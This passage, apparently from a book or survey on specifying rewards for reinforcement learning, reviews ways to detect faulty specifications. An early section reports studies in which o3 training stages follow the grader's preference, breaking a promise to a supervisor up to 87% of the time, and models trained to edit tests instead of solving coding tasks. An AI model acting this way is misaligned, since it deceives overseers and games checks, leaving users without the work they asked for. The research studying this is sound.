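Even a clear instruction with a suitable reward can fail at the last step, when training turns the reward into a policy. Suppose a coding model earns reward for code that does what the user asked. It may learn to do what users ask, or it may learn to work out what the *grader*, the automated process that scores it, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users ask for, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

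Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one kind of behaviour and users or developers who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far each followed the grader.

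They applied this to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at four stages of a training run, before any safety training. They began with harmless matters of style, such as whether code used single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 tests, later stages followed the grader's preference more strongly, whether it conflicted with the preferences of users, those of OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later stages had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

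Another test, this one of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then gave it a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
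| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high for the early-stage model and about 68 times as high for the late-stage model. The late-stage model's 87% rate was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so it broke its promise by default and became honest mainly after learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

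Better wording would not have prevented this, because the promise was explicit and the documents described the leadership's wishes plainly. If training has taught a model to pursue a high score, the model uses even a well-worded instruction only as a clue to what will score well. The suitcase robot's owner could have written a perfect instruction, and a capable model might still treat it as one piece of evidence about how somebody will grade the delivery.

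Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. On one coding style choice, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In the second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

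The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The method also needed a lot of adjustment. Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had deliberately trained to please users, and in three of four tests the method didn't show that the model put users above the grader. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product that OpenAI released.

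### The case for plain language

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) presents the optimistic view. People already express their aims in language, and a sentence such as "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions" conveys concepts that a designer would otherwise have to express as numbers. The same sentence applies in a warehouse or a kitchen. Language models also have common sense, which formal compilers lack.

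The strongest point in this argument is that a language model can apply common sense. A model that writes the suitcase robot's reward might add a penalty for broken lamps without being asked, and so fill the gap in the suitcase machine's rules. But an unrequested penalty is a default that nobody chose, like the hidden constants in Inkling, and the owner can object to it only if she knows it is there. The sentence about the robots also doesn't specify how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a collision, so the generated code has to settle that tradeoff even if nobody discussed it.

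Users can also correct the system in conversation, which may make up for a bad first guess. ROSETTA provides direct evidence here, because participants in its shorter tasks made four requests in a row:

| Request | Participants more satisfied than before | Average satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% |
| Second | 80% | 76% |
| Third | 80% | 77% |
| Fourth | 90% | 79% |

Most participants were still getting improvements at the fourth request, although the scores never returned to their initial level. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the decline partly to participants repeating difficult requests and partly to the conversation history. The prompt included the previous reward code, so mistakes from earlier rounds sometimes carried over into later ones.

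ROSETTA did clearly better than Eureka and Text2Reward when people changed the task, and about the same when they only corrected how the robot performed it. Each system got a single round per request in this comparison, which suits ROSETTA better because the other two were designed for several rounds of feedback on a fixed goal.

A user can also pair an instruction with a demonstration. In *Masked IRL* (2025), the command "Stay away" doesn't specify what to stay away from, so a language model compares the user's demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the user was avoiding. If several interpretations fit, the software trains on all of them without having the user choose one.

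Conversation works best for correcting faults that people can see. One ROSETTA participant watched the arm and wrote "Way too fast", and the system added a penalty for speed. Conversation is less useful for correcting a wet-tile penalty of 0.2, which keeps the suitcase robot dry only while the door is open. The owner sees nothing to correct until the robot has retrained with the door closed, and by then she may have stopped watching.

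## Ways to find out that a specification is wrong

The owner could have found the fault in her penalty without retraining the robot. A reward function gives a total for any run she can describe, so she could have worked out that the wet run earns 0.40 and a fifteen-step dry run earns 0.23, when the dry run should earn more. The calculation takes minutes, but she would have had to think of the closed door first.

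### Checking a reward on paper

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) turned calculations like this one into eight sanity checks. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely, usually after writing to the authors for missing details.

| Check | Sign of a problem | What they found |
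|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward covers how to drive as well as the outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless. | 13 of 19 papers used shaping. None of the eight examined closely discussed a guarantee. |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two runs against a clear human consensus. | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked. |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do. | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager has. |
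| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something undesirable that the reward encourages. | No disasters, but one car always tried to stay in the middle of the track. |
| Missing attributes | Something that matters is not in the reward. | All 10 lacked at least one. |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome. | No count given. |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the agent did well. | All 8 whose authors described their process. |
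| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, stopping conditions or step length. | 9 of 10 papers. |

The last three are only warning signs, while failing any of the others means that the reward has a flaw.

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The crash scored higher under most of the rewards because the progress before it earned more than the crash penalty took away. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, quote one such reward from 2019. A car earns 1 per step for driving at 80 km/h and loses 10 for a collision, so eleven steps of driving outweigh a crash.

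A reward can pass this comparison and still accept far too many crashes. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving and parking are equally good when the probability of success $p$ satisfies

$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car completes more than five trips per crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that the strictest of the nine published rewards would favour driving even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

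The designer can correct the trade-off with a larger crash penalty, but requiring 100,000 successful trips per crash would take a penalty of a million. A compiler that caps rewards between −2 and 2, as Inkling's did, would reduce the rewards for a success and a crash to 2 and −2, so a policy that crashed on almost half of all trips would still earn a positive average reward. A huge penalty can also teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start training from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

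The checks work equally well on a compiled reward, since they use only the returns of a few runs. They require pairs of runs on which people clearly agree and someone who can calculate the returns. Their weakness is that a person picks the pairs.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the comparison to a whole set of runs. A person ranks the runs, software ranks them again by their returns, and the *trajectory alignment coefficient* measures how well the rankings agree:

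$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

For example, suppose we add a fourth drive to the three above, in which the car arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, though most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

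Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if the runs compared start in the same way, so these harmless changes to a reward don't look like faults. But the coefficient gives every pair of runs the same weight. With 20 runs there are 190 pairs, and one reversal leaves a score of 0.99. If the reversed pair is at the top of the ranking, an agent that optimises the reward will do the wrong thing despite the high score.

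Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the grid task on which many experts had failed. Participants could watch 12 ranked runs throughout. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it, and they found the work easier when they had it. The study ranked the runs by the task's own measure of success in place of an expert's opinion, so it doesn't show how well the coefficient works when the expert is inconsistent or mistaken.

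In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips. All participants saw the returns their weights gave to the clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The result is fragile with so few people. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

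Tuning was still laborious, taking 44 adjustments on average with the coefficient and 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. This saves work, but a high score on the training comparisons is no longer an independent check of the reward.

### Finding the formula through dialogue

Ranking runs helps a designer who already has a reward. Other methods use examples to find the specification itself. DialogueSTL, which Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh (2022) present in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, starts from an English sentence and usually a single demonstration. For "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube" it works as follows:

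1. It splits the sentence into phrases and matches them to labels (*lampOn*, *itemOnRobot*) and operators. If it isn't confident about a phrase, it asks the user to rephrase it.
2. It lists the formulas that use each label exactly once. Here there are nine.
3. It asks whether the order of the tasks matters. The user says yes, which removes six.
4. It asks for details missing from the sentence, such as a time limit.
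5. It keeps a formula that is true of the demonstration and false of some negative examples.

The three formulas left after step 3 are

$$lampOn \wedge itemOnRobot \qquad lampOn \wedge F(itemOnRobot) \qquad F(lampOn \wedge F(itemOnRobot))$$

The lamp is off when the demonstration starts, so the demonstration satisfies only the last formula. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot with the formula's robustness as the reward.

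The user doesn't have to supply the negative examples. DialogueSTL creates them by cutting the demonstration short at various points and treating each shortened run as a failure, on the assumption that nobody demonstrates more than necessary. This assumption is wrong if, for example, the user picks up the cube and then backs away one step. The run up to the pickup already satisfies the right formula, but DialogueSTL has marked it as a failure, so it rejects that formula and finds no other.

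Restricting candidate formulas to labels from the sentence is a more serious problem because it causes no visible failure. The robot's grid also contains water. A user may carefully steer around it in the demonstration, but the sentence doesn't mention water, so no candidate formula does either, and the robot is free to drive through it.

### Asking which runs are acceptable

Suppose the suitcase robot's owner can't choose between formulas, and the software has two candidates: ¬wet ∧ ◇delivered, which is missing an "always", and the corrected version, □¬wet ∧ ◇delivered. The software searches for a run that satisfies only one of them. In one such run, the robot starts dry, touches the wet floor at the second step and delivers at the third. This run satisfies the first formula, which requires the robot to be dry only at the first step, but violates the corrected one, which requires it to be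 dry at every step.

The owner doesn't see either formula. The software shows her the run and asks whether it is acceptable. She says no, which eliminates the formula with the missing "always". But ¬wet U delivered is also false on this run, so a second question is necessary:

| Run | ¬wet ∧ ◇delivered | □¬wet ∧ ◇delivered | ¬wet U delivered | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, wet, delivered | true | false | false | unacceptable |
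| dry, delivered, wet | true | false | true | acceptable |

Only the formula ¬wet U delivered matches both answers. The owner's original sentence left open what should happen after delivery, and she has now settled that without reading any logic.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, by Rajarshi Roy and Xiaowei Huang, automates this procedure. The software starts with ten labelled runs and lists every formula up to a certain size that fits them. It takes a smallest formula as its current guess, finds a run on which the guess and a rival formula disagree, and asks for that run's label. It then discards every formula that conflicts with the answer. The process ends when all remaining formulas agree with the guess on every possible run.

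In tests on 36 target formulas, the software always found the target or an equivalent formula when it compared all rival formulas. Including the answers for the starting runs, it needed an average of 16 answers when runs could be any sequence of labels and about 12 when they had to be possible in a simulated environment. For the largest targets, it searched up to 5.1 million candidates and needed about 21 answers.

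The limit on formula size is essential. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) proves that most fragments of LTL contain formulas that no finite set of finite runs can single out. If the longest example has 50 steps, for instance, the examples can't separate "delivered eventually" from "delivered within 1,000 steps", because the two formulas agree on every run that short. A size limit excludes the second formula, which is enormous when written out. The paper suggests another remedy, showing patterns such as "any number of steps without a delivery, then a delivery".

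A simulated teacher answered all of Roy and Huang's questions without error. A real owner will make mistakes, and a single wrong answer permanently removes the formula she wants. If she is wrong 3% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 16 answers is 39%.

The software can also prompt for hints in plain language, such as that a delivery must follow every pickup. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. When the software used incorrect hints to exclude formulas, it found the target in only 43 of 80 runs in the simulated environments. Using hints only to decide which rival formulas to compare first was safe, but barely reduced the number of questions.

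### Breaking a goal into measurable parts

In *GO4RES*, Chan, Zilberman and Cheng try to prevent errors while the designer is writing the specification. They borrow the goal tree from requirements engineering, the part of software development that determines what a system has to do. The designer splits a general goal into smaller ones until a sensor can measure each, attaches a formula to each measurement and gives each branch a weight. Software assembles the reward from the tree.

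One example is a rover that parks itself. The top goal has four branches: parking in the spot (weight 1), avoiding collisions (3), finishing quickly (1) and finding a spot with enough space (0.5). If a goal requires all its parts, the software takes their weighted average. If any one part is enough, it takes the minimum or the maximum, whichever the designer chooses. A reader can trace each number in the result. For instance, avoiding collisions has 3/5.5 of the total weight, and half of that is for avoiding actual contact.

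The example also shows that a tidy structure doesn't prevent mistakes. The rover measures its distance to objects by lidar (laser) and by radar, and the printed reward, which the rover tries to make as small as possible, includes

$$\min\big(0.3\,(1-d_{lidar}),\; 1-d_{radar}\big)$$

where $d$ runs from 0 for the nearest objects to 1 for the farthest. Suppose an object is right beside the rover and only the lidar detects it. The two values are 0.3 and 0, so the object costs nothing. Chan, Zilberman and Cheng wanted the nearest object to count. The minimum would be right for distances, but they had already converted the distances into costs, for which they needed the maximum.

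The weight of 0.3 also has the opposite of its intended effect. It is supposed to represent low trust in the lidar, for example in fog, but a minimum selects the smaller value, so when both sensors measure the same distance, the less trusted one determines the cost. Comparing two imagined runs, one with an object beside the rover and one without, would have exposed the first error.

Chan and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and did not test it with users. They acknowledge that a domain expert still has to choose the goals, measurements and weights.

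### Whether people judge examples better than formulas

The methods that use examples assume that people who can't reliably write or read a formula can still judge a run. The best support comes from Greenman, Prasad and their colleagues, who found that each group they tested made fewer errors when matching a formula to a single run than when writing a formula. But those participants were given a formula, and their task had a correct answer. An owner answering a query compares the run with her own wishes, and nobody has measured how reliably people do that. She may not even have decided what she wants, as with the wet floor after delivery.

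The Hungry Thirsty study suggests that examples alone don't help much. Its participants had the ranked runs in every condition, but without the alignment coefficient they did only moderately better than guessing. They had to work out for themselves what each reward implied for the runs. Software should do that calculation, as it does with both distinguishing queries and the alignment coefficient, so that the person only has to make the judgement.

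Siu and colleagues found that people tend to approve the specifications they check. This tendency could be especially harmful in a sequence of queries. If the owner carelessly accepts the run "dry, wet, delivered", she eliminates both formulas that would have kept the robot dry on the way and keeps the one missing "always".

### Harm that never appears among the examples

Even a perfect judge can miss an error that doesn't show in the runs she sees. Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut that compares the current guess with only three rivals per round, and in simulated environments it produced a wrong formula in 135 of 320 attempts. They then checked each wrong formula on random runs, and found 3 of the 135 errors with 60 runs per formula and 21 with 300.

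The errors that remained hidden affected at most about 0.2% of random runs. At that rate, 60 runs have an 11% chance of including at least one that reveals the error, and the owner would have to judge about 1,500 to have a 95% chance. Such a rare error can still be harmful, because a trained agent doesn't behave at random. If the formula rewards a shortcut that random behaviour almost never finds, training can make the agent take it every time.

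Test runs should therefore include some from agents that have trained on the reward being tested. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a suspicious run from such an agent, changing it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original run earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. Muslimani and colleagues drew their 12 runs from agents partly trained on various rewards. Scores from sets this small closely matched scores from 1,200 runs, but the match doesn't show that either set contained every serious kind of harm.

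A query can't show a harm that the software has no label for. If the labels are *holding*, *wet* and *delivered*, a run in which the robot breaks a lamp looks the same as one in which it doesn't. If the owner watched a video instead, she would reject a dry delivery because of the broken lamp, and the software, which has no label for lamps, would discard every formula that allows dry deliveries.

Restricting queries to possible runs hides other differences. In one of Roy and Huang's environments, a taxi can't drop off a passenger it hasn't picked up, so no query can distinguish "drop off" from "pick up, then drop off". The two specifications are equivalent in this environment, but may not be if it changes.

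### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* addresses situations that the designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and should take into account where she expected to use it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The robot then calculates how likely each possible true reward is:

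$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde w$ contains the weights the designer wrote, $\tilde M$ is the training environment and $w$ is a candidate for the true weights. $\tilde\phi$ contains counts from training under the written reward, such as the number of steps and carpet tiles. The parameter $\beta$ is larger for a more reliable designer, $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the written reward, and $\tilde Z(w)$ accounts for the other rewards she could have written.

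Suppose the suitcase robot trains in a building with two routes, a four-step route that crosses two carpet tiles and a six-step route with no carpet. Its owner writes a reward of −1 per step and −2 per carpet tile, so the robot takes the longer route, which totals −6, while the shorter one totals −8. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the only other reward she might have written ignores carpet and leads to the short route.

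- If she really dislikes carpet that much, the two routes are worth −6 and −8 to her, and she writes this reward with probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-8})$, about 0.88.
- If she doesn't mind carpet, they are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is only about 0.12.

A robot that thought both equally likely beforehand should now be 88% sure that she dislikes carpet. Suppose also that the true value of crossing a wet tile could be −5, 0 or 5. The training building has no wet floor, so each route is worth the same to her in all three cases. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about wet tiles, and the robot should remain uncertain about their value.

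Then the robot moves to a building with two routes, a four-step route across one wet tile and an eight-step dry route. If it takes the written reward literally, it drives through the water, because the wet route scores −4 and the dry route scores −8. Averaging over the three possible rewards for the wet tile doesn't change its choice, because their mean is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. The wet tile might be worth −5, which would lower the wet route's score to −9, so the robot takes the dry route.

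"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grids where the designer had considered grass and dirt but not lava. Robots using the method entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some targets, and the robot chose a target on which both agreed. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector but received raw measurements of each cell. It did much worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that first sorted every cell into the known types. The robot then had to work out which weights on the raw measurements would produce the same behaviour, and how uncertain those weights were.

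The method requires almost nothing extra from the designer except a record of the training environment, but its caution can also make a robot avoid good outcomes. The robot in the example would avoid a new kind of tile even if it was worth 5 to its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask designers about such cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) applies the same kind of inference to a designer who selects a reward from a set of options.

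The experiments involved no human designers, and the method models designers' errors as random slips. Booth and colleagues found that most of their experts made a more systematic error, at some point scoring situations by how good they looked. The method also doesn't protect against a mistake that already affects training. If the suitcase robot trains on the original map with a penalty of 0.1, it drives through the water there, and inverse reward design treats this as evidence that its owner doesn't much mind it doing so.
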